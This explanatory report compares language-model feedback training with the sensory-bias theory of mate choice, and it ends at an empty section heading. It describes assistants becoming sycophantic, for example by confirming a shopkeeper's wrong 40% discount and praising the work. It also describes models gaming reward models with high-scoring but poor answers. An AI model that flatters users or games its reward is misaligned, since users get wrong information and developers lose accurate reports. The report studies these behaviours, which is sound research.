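# Feedback training as exploitation of a language model's preexisting biases: the comparison with sensory bias in sexual selection

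## What are feedback training and sensory bias?

Feedback training is the part of building a language model assistant in which people, or programs standing in for them, judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more of the answers the judges favour. Sensory bias is a theory from evolutionary biology about where mating preferences come from. It holds that an animal's taste in mates can be a by-product of senses that evolved for other purposes, such as finding food, and that courtship displays then evolve to fit that taste. Models that have gone through feedback training often agree with users who are wrong and praise work that doesn't deserve it. A biologist might suspect that the training exploits a tendency the model already had, as a courtship display exploits an existing taste. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on the details of both processes.

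### From text predictor to assistant

A language model begins as a neural network with random parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In pretraining, developers feed it a very large body of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next word, or piece of a word, from the ones before. The result is called a base model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes base models as generally not yet suited to practical applications. A base model given a question may answer it, but it may also continue with more questions, because the text it was trained on includes exam papers, where one question often follows another.

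Pretraining gives a language model a very wide range of behaviour, good and bad, and developers then have to select from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. An assistant should be able to recognise the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers.

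The classic procedure for doing so comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an assistant named InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to a range of requests. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate good replies.

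Comparing replies is much quicker than writing good ones, so the contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into judgments about which of two answers is better (nine answers give 36 pairs). The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers asked them to put helpfulness to the user first during this phase, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Putting helpfulness first leaves at least some room for a judge to reward an answer that pleases the user over one that corrects them.

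Even comparisons are too slow if a person has to make one for every answer the model produces in training. The researchers therefore fitted a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. The usual way to connect scores to judgments is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

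P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

A has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, about 73% if it leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The procedure doesn't record why a judge preferred an answer. If judges slightly favour long answers, or answers that agree with the person asking, those answers will tend to score higher. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time, close to how often the contractors agreed among themselves.

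In the last step, the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those the judges saw, so enough training on its scores will lead the assistant to produce strange answers that score well without being good. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The weight of the penalty controls the optimisation strength. A lighter penalty lets training move the assistant further towards high scores, which also increases the effect of any slight lean in those scores.

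The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Similar contractors had guided the training, so this preference alone can't rule out that the model had merely learned to please them. But InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. Feedback training can make a model more accurate, so an account on which it only corrupts would be wrong.

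Developers have since found shorter routes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning: it trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while aiming at the same balance between score and distance from the starting model. Best-of-N selection doesn't change the assistant at all. It draws N answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat N as another dial for optimisation strength, since the best of a hundred answers lies further out among the high scorers than the best of two. (RLHF, in their title, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure with a reward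 model.)

Current training pipelines have more stages than the one of 2022, and people are less directly involved in them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete eight-stage recipe from Amazon. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on about nine million examples. Six rounds of reinforcement learning follow, covering reasoning, programming, following instructions and using tools. In many of these rounds a program can check the result, for instance by running tests on the code. The developers put training against a reward model last because that kind of reward is the easiest to game, and this order gives the assistant less time to learn to game it. They commissioned no new human judgments and took every score in the final stage from a publicly available reward model.

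The judges whose verdicts steer training now include neural networks as well as people. A good share of the fine-tuning examples in *Rufus-Air* came from earlier language models, so a model that has not yet reached its preference stage may already have picked up habits that an earlier model's preference training put into the examples. To work out what the judges did to a model, the base model is therefore a better place to look for the biases that were there beforehand.

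### What sycophancy covers

Sycophancy in an assistant means agreeing with or praising the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Suppose a shopkeeper pastes a price list into a chat and writes: "I'm taking 20% off everything and then another 20% for members, so members get 40% off. Does this look right?" Members actually get 36% off, because the second discount applies to the already reduced price. A sycophantic assistant replies that 40% is exactly right and that the list is superb.

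That short reply contains two faults, and a third could easily have followed. The wrong figure is deference if the same model would have said 36% when asked for the sum without a proposed answer, because the shopkeeper's claim then changed the model's answer. Capitulation happens later in a conversation, when the model has said 36% but drops that answer after the shopkeeper writes back, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The remark about a superb piece of work is flattery, which is undue praise or validation, and would be even if the model had got the percentage right.

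Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguish deference, where the user's claim comes before the question, from capitulation, where it comes in a second message after the model has answered. They argue that researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy partly because some measured one behaviour and some the other. Changing an answer is sometimes right. If the shopkeeper had explained that both discounts apply to the original price, 40% would be correct and the model should say so. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts giving way to repeated pushing as sycophancy but excludes revision in response to better evidence.

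Flattery is a less closely related behavior. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how positively it evaluates the position, the work or the person. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can flatter without changing its underlying judgment. Whether such warmth does harm depends a good deal on the setting.

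There is also some evidence from inside the models that deference and flattery can be separated. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, recorded a model's internal activity on examples with and without a given behaviour and took the difference between the two averages. Adding that difference back in while the model was running made the behaviour more frequent. Adding the difference for agreement with false claims had almost no effect on praise, and adding the one for praise had almost no effect on agreement. Most of their material was simple sums and plain facts, and they counted any exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the user had earned it, so the result is little guide to subtler kinds of flattery. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a finding about deference applies to flattery, or that fixing one will fix the other.

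### Mate choice and the bias that came first

Charles Darwin divided sexual selection into contests between rivals of the same sex and choice of mates by the other sex. The comparison with feedback training concerns mate choice. The glossary of *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) defines a mating preference as a bias in mate choice that skews matings towards individuals with particular traits. In the textbook case males display and females choose, but in many species males also choose and females also compete. This report therefore calls the animal that displays the signaller, and the animal that perceives the display and responds to it the receiver.

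Choosing a mate takes time and can be dangerous, and a receiver that is too picky may not mate at all. Biologists have several explanations for why receivers would still care about the colour of a fin or the pitch of a call. One is direct benefits: preferred signallers provide food, a safe territory, care for the young or something else useful. Another is good genes: the display indicates genetic quality that the receiver's offspring will inherit. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described a runaway process, in which genes for a preference and genes for the preferred trait come to be inherited together, so a preference that spreads the trait also spreads itself. Other explanations are based on sexual conflict, where the best outcome for one sex is not the best for the other. In these, receivers can appear choosy because they resist matings that would do them more harm than good.

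Sensory bias differs from these in that the preference exists before the signal. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* classes it as a "receiver-first" mechanism. Natural selection has tuned the receiver's eyes and ears for feeding or avoiding predators, and this tuning happens to make some sights and sounds more stimulating than others. A signaller that happens to produce one of these gets more matings, and the display spreads. In the túngara frog, the example in *From neurons to novelty*, males evolved a low-pitched "chuck" at the end of the call that matches a sensitivity already present in the females' hearing. Establishing that the sensitivity is older than the chuck requires experiments and evolutionary family trees.

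Lindsay and colleagues use "receiver bias" as the wider term for biases that arise in the sense organs, in the brain's processing of sensory information, or in learning. They suggest that receiver bias may be the proper null model of sexual selection, the explanation to rule out before considering others, because it can both start a display and drive its exaggeration without the preference evolving alongside. Their paper presents positions from a workshop and does not test them, and other biologists had already proposed Fisher's process as the null model. The theories are also compatible. A preference that began as an accident of hearing may persist because it now leads females to better mates, and *The Evolution of Same-sex Sexual Behavior* lists exploitation of preexisting biases, the Fisher process and the benefits of choice as parts of one body of theory.

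Sensory bias adds a claim about order, that the preference came before the trait, and this might also hold for language models. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference training as typically reshaping behaviour "within an already reachable region". Shapira and colleagues argue that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one, so the source must lie in the scores and, behind them, in the judges' preferences. But "already reachable" is a weak condition. A base model can produce almost any sentence with some small probability, including flattering ones, so by that standard every habit an assistant acquired would count as preexisting. The frog's hearing favoured low notes rather than merely permitting a response to them. For the comparison to hold, the base model or the judges must likewise have favoured agreement or praise before preference training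 began.

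## How do biologists show that a bias came before the signal?

Preferences don't fossilize, so biologists infer their history from living animals. They test whether females respond to a display that males of their own species lack. If the females do, and if the display appeared late in the family tree, the preference probably goes back to an ancestor they share with the species that have the display. The answer depends a good deal on which species the researchers tested and how they presented the display. Two of the best-known cases look weaker now than they did in the 1990s.

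### Terms and criteria

Biologists use three overlapping terms. Preexisting bias, the broadest, is any tendency in the senses or the brain to favour a trait that no signaller yet has. Sensory exploitation originally referred to changes in existing displays, such as a call shifting towards whatever frequency most stimulates the female's ear. A sensory trap triggers a whole response that evolved in another part of life. Fiddler crabs crossing open mud tend to head for upright objects, where they can hide, and males of one species sometimes build a mud pillar at the burrow entrance. A female moving between burrows is drawn to the pillar and ends up beside the male.

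A preexisting bias can be left over from a function the animal has since lost, or it can be an accident of how nervous systems are built, so it doesn't have to be useful. Likewise, if a base model tends towards agreement, that tendency should count as preexisting whether or not it ever helped the model predict text.

Alexandra Basolo, a biologist who worked on swordtail fish, proposed four criteria for showing that a trait evolved through a preexisting bias. Rodd, Hughes and colleagues (2002), in *A possible non-sexual origin of mate preference*, apply them to guppies. In slightly simplified form:

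1. Females choose mates by the trait.
2. The trait is new: the ancestors lacked it or had only a primitive version.
3. The preference is old: the ancestors already had it.
4. The senses or the brain have a bias that matches the direction of the preference.

The second and third criteria contain the claim about order and are hard to establish. Rival theories predict other sequences. If females prefer a trait because it indicates good genes, the trait should come first and the preference later. In Fisher's runaway process, the two evolve together. But these histories can look alike on a family tree. If a bias came first but males evolved a matching display before the lineage next split, every living species would have both the preference and the display or neither, just as in Fisher's process. The theory is therefore hard to falsify, because a tree without the expected pattern can't refute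 it.

Biologists have to infer an ancestor's preferences from those of its descendants. Researchers who study language models have an easier task, because developers often keep the base model that an assistant was made from. Anyone with access to the base model can put the same questions to both models.

### Túngara frogs

The male túngara frog's call begins with a whine, which is enough for a female to recognise him. He can add one or more short chucks, which make the call more attractive. In 1990, Michael Ryan, James Fox, Walter Wilczynski and Stanley Rand published measurements of the females' hearing, which Ryan discussed in a later interview (Sridhar 2017, *Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*). A frog's inner ear has one organ for low frequencies and another for higher ones. The second organ, which responds to the chuck, was most sensitive somewhat below the frequency of the average chuck.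 Larger males make lower chucks, so this explained why females favour larger males' chucks.

Males of *Engystomops coloradorum*, a close relative, never evolved chucks, but the females' ears had the same sensitivity. From this, Ryan and his colleagues concluded that the sensitivity was older than the chuck, and that neither a runaway process nor natural selection on mate choice had produced it.

A female can be sensitive to a sound without preferring it. Ryan and Rand later added three túngara chucks to the end of the *E. coloradorum* male's call and played it to *E. coloradorum* females. The females preferred this call to the ordinary one, so they seemed to like a sound that males of their species had never made. For years this was the standard example of a preexisting bias.

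In *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, Ron (2008) retested the same population, this time with a single chuck, and also tested two other species without chucks. Each female sat under a funnel in the middle of a dark, padded chamber, between two loudspeakers. One played the call of her own species, and the other played the same call with a chuck added. After three minutes Ron lifted the funnel and waited for her to come within 10 centimetres of a speaker. Ron combined the results with those of other groups, including Tárano and Ryan (2002), who had tested a frog from a neighbouring genus.

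| Frog | Do males make chucks? | Females choosing the plain call | Females choosing the call with a chuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Túngara frog (*E. pustulosus*) | Yes | 527 | 3,135 |
| *E. petersi*, Yasuní | Yes | 2 | 13 |
| *E. petersi*, Puyo | No | 7 | 15 |
| *E. petersi*, La Selva | No | 7 | 11 |
| *E. coloradorum* | No | 9 | 11 |
| *E. randi* | No | 14 | 5 |
| *E.* species D | No | 13 | 6 |
| *Physalaemus enesefae* | No | 15 | 12 |

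Only the two frog species whose males make chucks showed a statistically significant preference for them. *E. randi* females significantly preferred the call without a chuck. Ron mapped these results onto a family tree based on DNA and inferred that the common ancestor of the genus lacked the preference. A statistical comparison also favoured a history in which the chuck and the preference evolved together. Ron concluded that Fisher's process or good genes could explain the chuck, and found no support for Ryan and Rand's account.

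Ron suggests that the earlier test came out differently because it added three chucks to the call. One chuck raises the energy of an *E. coloradorum* call by 29%, while three nearly double it, and frogs generally prefer more energetic calls. The females in the earlier test may have responded to the extra energy, whatever form it took. Ron also measured how much of each call's energy falls in the range of the high-frequency organ. The plain calls of most species had more energy there than the túngara frog's call with its chuck, so the idea that females prefer chucks because only chucks reach that organ can't be right as it stands.

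However, Ron's negative results are less solid than they may look. With 20 females, the usual test detects a preference only if at least 15 choose the chuck. If 70% of a species' females preferred chucks, an experiment of that size would miss the preference more than half the time. The *E. petersi* females from Puyo chose the chuck 15 times out of 22, which was too few for the main analysis to count as a preference. A second analysis, which used the proportions themselves, put the genus's ancestor at 53%, close to indifference. Ron had preference data for only half the species in the genus. Filling the gaps at random, with even odds of a preference, left the ancestor's state ambiguous in all 20 attempts. Ron's analysis also leaves open the possibility that the preference came before the chuck within the branch of the genus that contains the túngara frog.

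The original finding about the ear still holds, and it explains why females prefer low chucks to high ones in frogs that make chucks. The evidence is now mixed on whether it also explains why females came to like chucks at all. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* (Mizuno and Soma, 2023) still gives the older account, presenting the frogs as a notable example in which females share the preference whether or not their own males make the complex call.

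Some of the difficulty may come from treating hearing and liking as the same thing. Rosenthal (2018), in *Evaluation and hedonic value in mate choice*, separates sensation from evaluation, the step at which the brain marks a stimulus as attractive, uninteresting or repellent. In túngara frogs, the first stages of hearing in the brain respond to many kinds of call in both sexes. At a later stage, a midbrain region that links hearing to movement still responds to a range of calls in males, but only to calls of their own species in females. On this view, a display that produces a stronger signal from the ear could become attractive, but the brain can still mark it as uninteresting or repellent, as in the *E. randi* females.

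### Swordtail fish

Male swordtails have a long, coloured extension of the tail fin, called a sword, which their relatives the platyfish lack. In 1990 Basolo attached artificial swords to male platyfish and found that female platyfish preferred these males to males without swords. In 1995 Basolo reported the same preference in *Priapella*, a related genus whose males also lack swords. The *Priapella* result is better evidence that the preference came before the sword, because *Priapella* branched off before swordtails and platyfish split from each other. On a DNA-based family tree that Axel Meyer and colleagues published in 1994, swords seemed to have evolved and been lost more than once, so platyfish might have had ancestors with swords and the females' preference might be left over from them.

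In 1998, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans raised a different objection, that females might like swords simply because swords make males longer. Using video images of males, they found that female swordtails preferred a male with a sword to one without, but lost the preference when the swordless male was enlarged to the same total length. The bias could still have come first, since a preference for size could easily be older than the sword, but the result points to a bias toward size rather than swords. Bigger bodies would have satisfied that preference equally well, so it can't explain why these fish evolved a sword in particular. A bias that almost any enlargement would satisfy meets Basolo's fourth criterion only loosely.

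Size is also only part of the explanation. Rosenthal reports that the preference for longer swords has weakened in one swordtail lineage, disappeared in another and reversed in a third, even though females still preferred larger bodies. If females preferred swords only because they add length, the two preferences should have changed together. The species must differ in how they evaluate a sword, which limits how much biologists can predict from an ancestral bias alone.

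A similar problem could come up with language models, because judges who prefer longer answers will reward flattery whenever it adds a sentence. To show that judges prefer flattery itself, researchers need to compare answers of the same length, just as the enlarged male controlled for length in the sword experiment.

### Guppies and orange objects

Female guppies in most populations prefer males with larger or more intensely orange spots. In Trinidad, Rodd and colleagues had seen guppies of both sexes crowd around orange fruit that fell into their streams, including cabrehash fruit, which contains protein and sugar. Food is scarce in these streams. The researchers suspected that guppies had evolved an attraction to orange because it helped them find fruit, and that the mating preference was a by-product. If so, males should also be attracted to orange objects. Populations with a stronger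 attraction to such objects should also have females with a stronger preference for orange males.

The researchers laid painted discs on stream beds at eight sites, one colour at a time, and watched each for five minutes. Adult females pecked the orange discs 117 times, the red ones 68 times, and the black, green and yellow ones 13 times in total. Males pecked 91 times, 88 of them at orange or red discs.

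The laboratory experiment used 149 guppies, the grandchildren of wild fish from six populations. The researchers had raised them under the same conditions so that differences between populations would be genetic. Each fish spent seven minutes in a tank with eight coloured discs on the bottom. The researchers then compared the fish's pecking at the discs with the mating preferences of the same populations. To measure those preferences, they presented females with males that had eaten different amounts of carotenoids, the pigments that produce the males' orange colour. Females' pecking at orange discs accounted for 94% of the variation among populations in how strongly females preferred the more colourful males, and males' pecking accounted for 74%.

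That 94% is the most quoted number in the study, but it comes from only three independent comparisons. The six populations came from three rivers, two from each, and the researchers plotted each population's difference from the average for its river. The two populations from a river necessarily differ from that average by equal and opposite amounts, so the second adds no new information. A very high correlation is much easier to get from three comparisons than from six. Pecking at red discs didn't correlate with the mating preference at all, although wild guppies went for red almost as readily as for orange.

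Rodd and colleagues say their evidence meets the first and fourth of Basolo's criteria. The other two would require mapping colour and preference across the guppy's relatives, which nobody had done. The scattered results from those relatives don't all agree. Females of two related species preferred males with an unusual orange mark on the back fin, though the evidence came from a single such male of each species, and one of the marks was a tumour. In *Poecilia picta*, whose males do have orange spots, another group found no sign that females cared about them. Rodd and colleagues propose that the bias disappears where the ecology no longer supports it, for instance where there is little fruit, and they would add this condition to Basolo's list. The idea is sensible, but without independent data on the fruit, researchers could use it to explain away almost any failure to find the preference.

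Guppy colour also has a good-genes explanation. A male's orange depends partly on his diet and parasites, so a female can use it as a clue to his condition. *Condition-dependent expression of pre- and postcopulatory sexual traits in guppies* (2013) cites several studies in which males with more orange had better sperm, and two in which these males did better when their sperm competed with another male's. A female who prefers orange may therefore get a better father for her young.

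Rodd and colleagues replied to one version of this. If females used orange to judge how good a male is at finding food, their preference should vary with the local scarcity of carotenoids, and an earlier study had found that it didn't. The sperm results are harder to dismiss, but they concern what the preference does for females now. The preference could have begun with fruit and persisted because orange males were also good mates.

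At one site, Tripp Trace, female guppies apparently had no preference for orange mates but were strongly attracted to orange discs. Rodd and colleagues take this as evidence against the reverse explanation, that a preference for orange mates led to a preference for orange food. It also means that an attraction to orange food can exist without affecting mate choice. Biologists who find a bias therefore still have to show that it affects the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

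### Hunger as a test

A courtship display that works through a feeding response should work better on a hungry animal. Heather Proctor used this prediction in 1991 with a water mite, *Neumania papillator*. The female ambushes small crustaceans, which she detects by the vibrations they make in the water. A courting male trembles his legs near her at a similar frequency, and she often turns and grabs him as she would grab prey. Proctor found that hungry females responded to males more than well-fed ones did. That ties the display to feeding much more directly than a matching colour could. Proctor then placed the behaviour on a family tree, and Ron counts the mites among only three cases apart from the frogs in which researchers had traced the bias back to before the trait. (The swordtails are another, and the third is a family of Mexican fish, the goodeids.)

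The recent finch experiment took a similar approach. About a quarter of the 134 species of estrildid finch have white dots in their plumage, often in both sexes, and their common ancestor very probably had none. All of them eat seeds, and Mizuno and Soma suspected that an attraction to small, pale, round things came before the dots. They tested 95 birds of 12 species, putting each bird alone in a cage with a printed pattern of white dots and another of white stripes. They counted how often it looked at each pattern during an hour, first on a day without food and then on a day with food.

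Hungry birds directed about 61.5% of their looks at the dots (95% interval 50.7% to 70.3%). Once they had food, the share was 56.1%, which could be due to chance. The preference did not differ reliably between species with and without dotted plumage, or between males and females, as one would expect if it were old and related to food. The researchers' reconstruction gave a 62.2% probability that the common ancestor preferred dots when hungry.

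This evidence is encouraging but modest, since a probability of 62.2% leaves a lot of room for an ancestor without the preference. Some species contributed very few birds (the painted firetail was represented by a single female). When the researchers dropped the three species with birds of only one sex, the preference was significant in fed birds too, at 59%, which weakens the link to hunger. Every bird also saw the patterns hungry on the first day and fed on the second, so some of the difference could be due to boredom. Looking at a piece of paper is also very different from choosing a mate, so it remains uncertain whether the finches meet the first of Basolo's criteria.

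### What does the bias explain?

In 2005 Rebecca Fuller, David Houle and Joseph Travis argued that biologists had been using sensory bias to explain two different things. The first is the design of signals, such as why a display is orange rather than blue, or low rather than high. The second is the preference itself. According to this second explanation, females prefer orange mates because natural selection shaped their vision for some other task, and the consequences of mate choice have had little effect on the preference. Fuller, Houle and Travis judged that this explanation remained untested, although the theory was by then about twenty years old.

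The two claims are easy to confuse because the same experiments seem to test both. If female guppies like orange, males with more orange will get more matings whether the reason for the taste is fruit, good genes or accident. Finding that a display fits a taste, or even that the taste is older than the display, therefore doesn't show what produced the taste. To test the second claim, biologists would have to change the selection on feeding and see whether mating preferences change with it.

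Selection for spotting fruit will alter mate choice only to the extent that the same genetic variants affect both. *A reexamination of theoretical arguments that indirect selection on mate preference is likely to be weaker than direct selection* (2022) describes this as an overlooked limitation of the theory. If some variants improve the ability to spot fruit without affecting mate choice, that ability can evolve while mate choice stays the same.

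A preference can also keep changing after a display has appeared. *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias* (2012) distinguishes the origin of a preference from its later strengthening or weakening, which sexual selection may control. Some biases may also have originated in mating itself. According to *Why do ovigerous females approach courting males?* (2016), a study of fiddler crabs, biases from feeding and predator avoidance often became the basis of courtship, but this shouldn't be assumed in every case. Females approached faster-waving males both when looking for a mate and when looking for a burrow, so the response could have begun in either setting.

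For language models, the comparison mainly needs the first claim, that training shapes answers to fit a bias that already existed. A base model might favour agreement because it learned from text in which people mostly agree with one another, or human judges might favour it because agreement is pleasant. Either explanation is compatible with the first claim, but the second claim, about why the bias existed, would need evidence of the particular cause.

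Researchers have since run some of the tests that Fuller, Houle and Travis wanted, with weak results. In *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model* (2009), Fuller selected simulated neural networks for their food choices and found only small, inconsistent changes in their mate choices. In 2018, Gemma Cole and John Endler reported a test on live guppies from populations they had bred for attraction to red or blue objects while feeding. Male colours had changed in the expected direction. Female mating preferences had changed only weakly, and Cole and Endler could not rule out other explanations, such as social experience.

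Guppies can also learn a colour preference from food and apply it to mates within one lifetime, without any genetic change. Herdegen-Radwan (2022), in *Can female guppies learn to like male colours?*, trained females to expect food with either orange or black, then showed them videos of males with digitally recoloured spots. The two groups' preferences diverged, each towards the colour it had learned to associate with food. This makes the fruit explanation more plausible, but it also makes evidence from wild populations harder to interpret, because a mating preference could come from a fish's own diet as well as from its ancestors' diet. Rodd and colleagues thought this unlikely for their laboratory guppies, which had eaten food of several colours and so had little reason to associate only orange and red with food.

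## Who plays the receiver when a language model is trained?

A biologist studying courtship knows from the start which animal is the signaller and which is the receiver, but in language model training these roles can be assigned in two ways. In the judge mapping, the model's answers are the displays and the judges are the receivers, and training fits the answers to the judges' biases. In the model mapping, the judges' feedback is the stimulus and the model is the receiver, so the model's pretrained dispositions determine what the feedback brings out. Either mapping could explain why assistants become sycophantic, but the first places the preexisting bias in the judges and the second places it in the model.

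| Part in the biology | Judge mapping | Model mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller | The assistant writing the answers | The judges, or the developers who pass on their verdicts |
| Signal | An answer | The feedback on an answer |
| Receiver | Human raters and reward models | The model in training |
| Preexisting bias | A lean towards agreement or praise | A pretrained tendency to agree or praise |
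| Origin of the bias in another task | Protecting one's self-regard, saving effort when checking claims | Predicting text |
| What the signaller gains | Answers of that kind become more frequent | Nothing obvious |
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the people who later use the assistant | Users, and developers who wanted accuracy |

### Judges as receivers

On the judge mapping, a habit in how the model answers corresponds to a courtship display. If judges favour answers that open with praise, training makes such answers more probable, and this increase corresponds to a male's mating success. The comparison doesn't require the model to want anything. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human sycophancy, which is deliberate and goal-directed, with AI sycophancy, which results from a system's architecture, training data and objectives. This difference is a good reason not to compare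 a chatbot to a human flatterer, but it doesn't weaken the comparison with a frog, because a male frog can attract a female without understanding how she hears.

The judges' bias also has plausible origins outside the task of rating answers. *Alignment Without Understanding* points to self-affirmation theory, which holds that people are motivated to protect their sense of self-worth. Flattery from a machine can appeal to that motive just as flattery from a person does. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) instead proposes that people look less closely at reports that confirm what they already believe. They are then more likely to miss mistakes in an answer that agrees with them, which gives sycophancy an advantage even if nobody rewards agreement as such. This is the closer parallel to sensory bias, because the bias would be a by-product of directing limited attention to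 surprises, which is usually sensible. The mechanism is theoretical, however, and whether paid raters check answers this way still has to be measured.

Unlike a female choosing a mate, the person who judges a model's answers may not be the one harmed by a bad choice. A female who responds to a misleading display may lose time or end up with a poor mate. A contractor who prefers a flattering answer still gets paid, while the shopkeeper with the wrong members' price loses money. The comparison fits best when the people who judge the answers are also the ones harmed by bad ones, as when developers learn from users' own ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people preferred and trusted sycophantic models even though these could make their judgment worse.

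Exposure to sycophancy doesn't always harm the receiver, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives a simple model in which two users start with opposite beliefs and consult the same AI. The AI has one noisy piece of evidence, but shades its message towards each user's leaning. Users who know how much it shades its messages can correct for it, and on average their choices move closer together, just as they would with an honest adviser. The users harmed in this model are those who underestimate the shading, and their choices converge less.

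Reward models complicate the comparison of the judge to the receiver. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it could lean towards agreement because the human judges did or because of its own pretraining. If the assistant came from similar pretraining, it might share that tendency with the reward model from the start.

### The model as receiver

Treating the model as the receiver has some initial appeal. Another task shaped the pretrained model's tendencies before the feedback existed, and the model may respond to the feedback in ways nobody designed. Two base models could respond differently to identical feedback, much as females of two fish species respond differently to the same sword.

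But in sensory bias, the response to a display makes the display more common, and that loop is missing here. A model's response to verdicts doesn't produce more judges, and a verdict that happens to trigger flattery doesn't become more frequent as a result. Developers benefit when a model responds well to feedback, but sycophancy is normally a nuisance to them. A developer who tries several sets of rating instructions and keeps whichever works best partly recreates the loop. Even then, the process spreads a way of giving instructions, which doesn't explain the sycophancy.

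The model's dispositions also play a different role from a chooser's taste. A frog's taste selects among males. A model's tendency to agree determines how many agreeing answers it writes, and so how many the judges can reward, but it doesn't select among pieces of feedback. In biological terms, the model's dispositions correspond to inherited variation among the signallers.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) study such variation in a small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Their artificial model had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and all answers to a prompt began equally likely. Some answers had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training made the trait more common when better answers tended to have it and less common when they tended to lack it. If no answer had the trait, training could not increase it. A base model that sometimes agrees with mistaken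 users likewise gives judges something to select, so its sycophancy would also fit the judge mapping.

Treating the model as the receiver is more useful for explaining how a reward for one answer affects others. Training that rewards agreement about arithmetic may also change what the model says about politics, depending on which situations pretraining has led it to treat as similar. The guppies that Herdegen-Radwan trained with coloured food similarly carried a colour preference over to mates. This part of the comparison concerns generalisation and doesn't require a signaller that benefits.

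### Gradient updates and populations

Some critics would reject both mappings because training isn't evolution. Developers usually take one model and adjust its parameters by gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each parameter would improve the result. They don't breed a population of assistants and let the most flattering ones reproduce. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent makes targeted changes to every parameter.

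Pope (2023) makes a more general version of this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. Natural selection alters genes once in a generation, while each animal learns throughout its life and loses most of that learning at death. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Human abilities took off when culture let people pass on some of this learning, and AI training has no comparable bottleneck. Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind an evolutionary event, and AI development lacks that mechanism, the event is no evidence about AI.

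Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every argument from historical cases. He adds that if human evolution had brought slow and steady gains in ability, people would reasonably expect something different from AI, so the actual history must count as some evidence. He seems right that the history is evidence. For sensory bias, however, Pope's rule is helpful because it directs attention to the mechanism. The judge mapping needs answers that vary, judges that favour some of them, and a procedure that makes the favoured kind more common. Feedback training has all three, and the mapping doesn't depend on the contrast between genes and lifetime learning.

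Training has a population if one looks at answers instead of models. Soubki and colleagues treat each pair of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population, and a training step as a change in the members' frequencies. The change in a trait's average then follows an equation that George Price devised for natural selection. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, for example, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes a training method designed in explicitly evolutionary terms, in which a majority vote among the answers provides selection and a bonus for novel reasoning preserves variation.

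Evolutionary game theorists describe this kind of growth with the replicator equation:

rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

In the replicator equation, types that do better than average spread, and a type with no share stays at zero. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), certain reinforcement learning rules become this equation as their steps shrink towards zero, a result it credits to Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin (1997). Language model training takes steps of finite size and uses the same parameters for every answer, so raising the probability of one answer also shifts the probabilities of others. The equation leaves out that side effect and is therefore an approximation of the training.

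The update method can also matter, even when the objective is the same. Evolution strategies try random changes to a model's parameters and move towards the changes that score well, which is much closer to mutation and selection. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that they preserve a broader range of reasoning than GRPO does on the same objective. It also cites evidence that GRPO can leave a model less likely than its base model to find at least one correct answer in many attempts, even as its first attempts improve. A biologist might therefore correctly predict which kind of answer will spread but misjudge how much variety will survive.

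### A game with a biased judge

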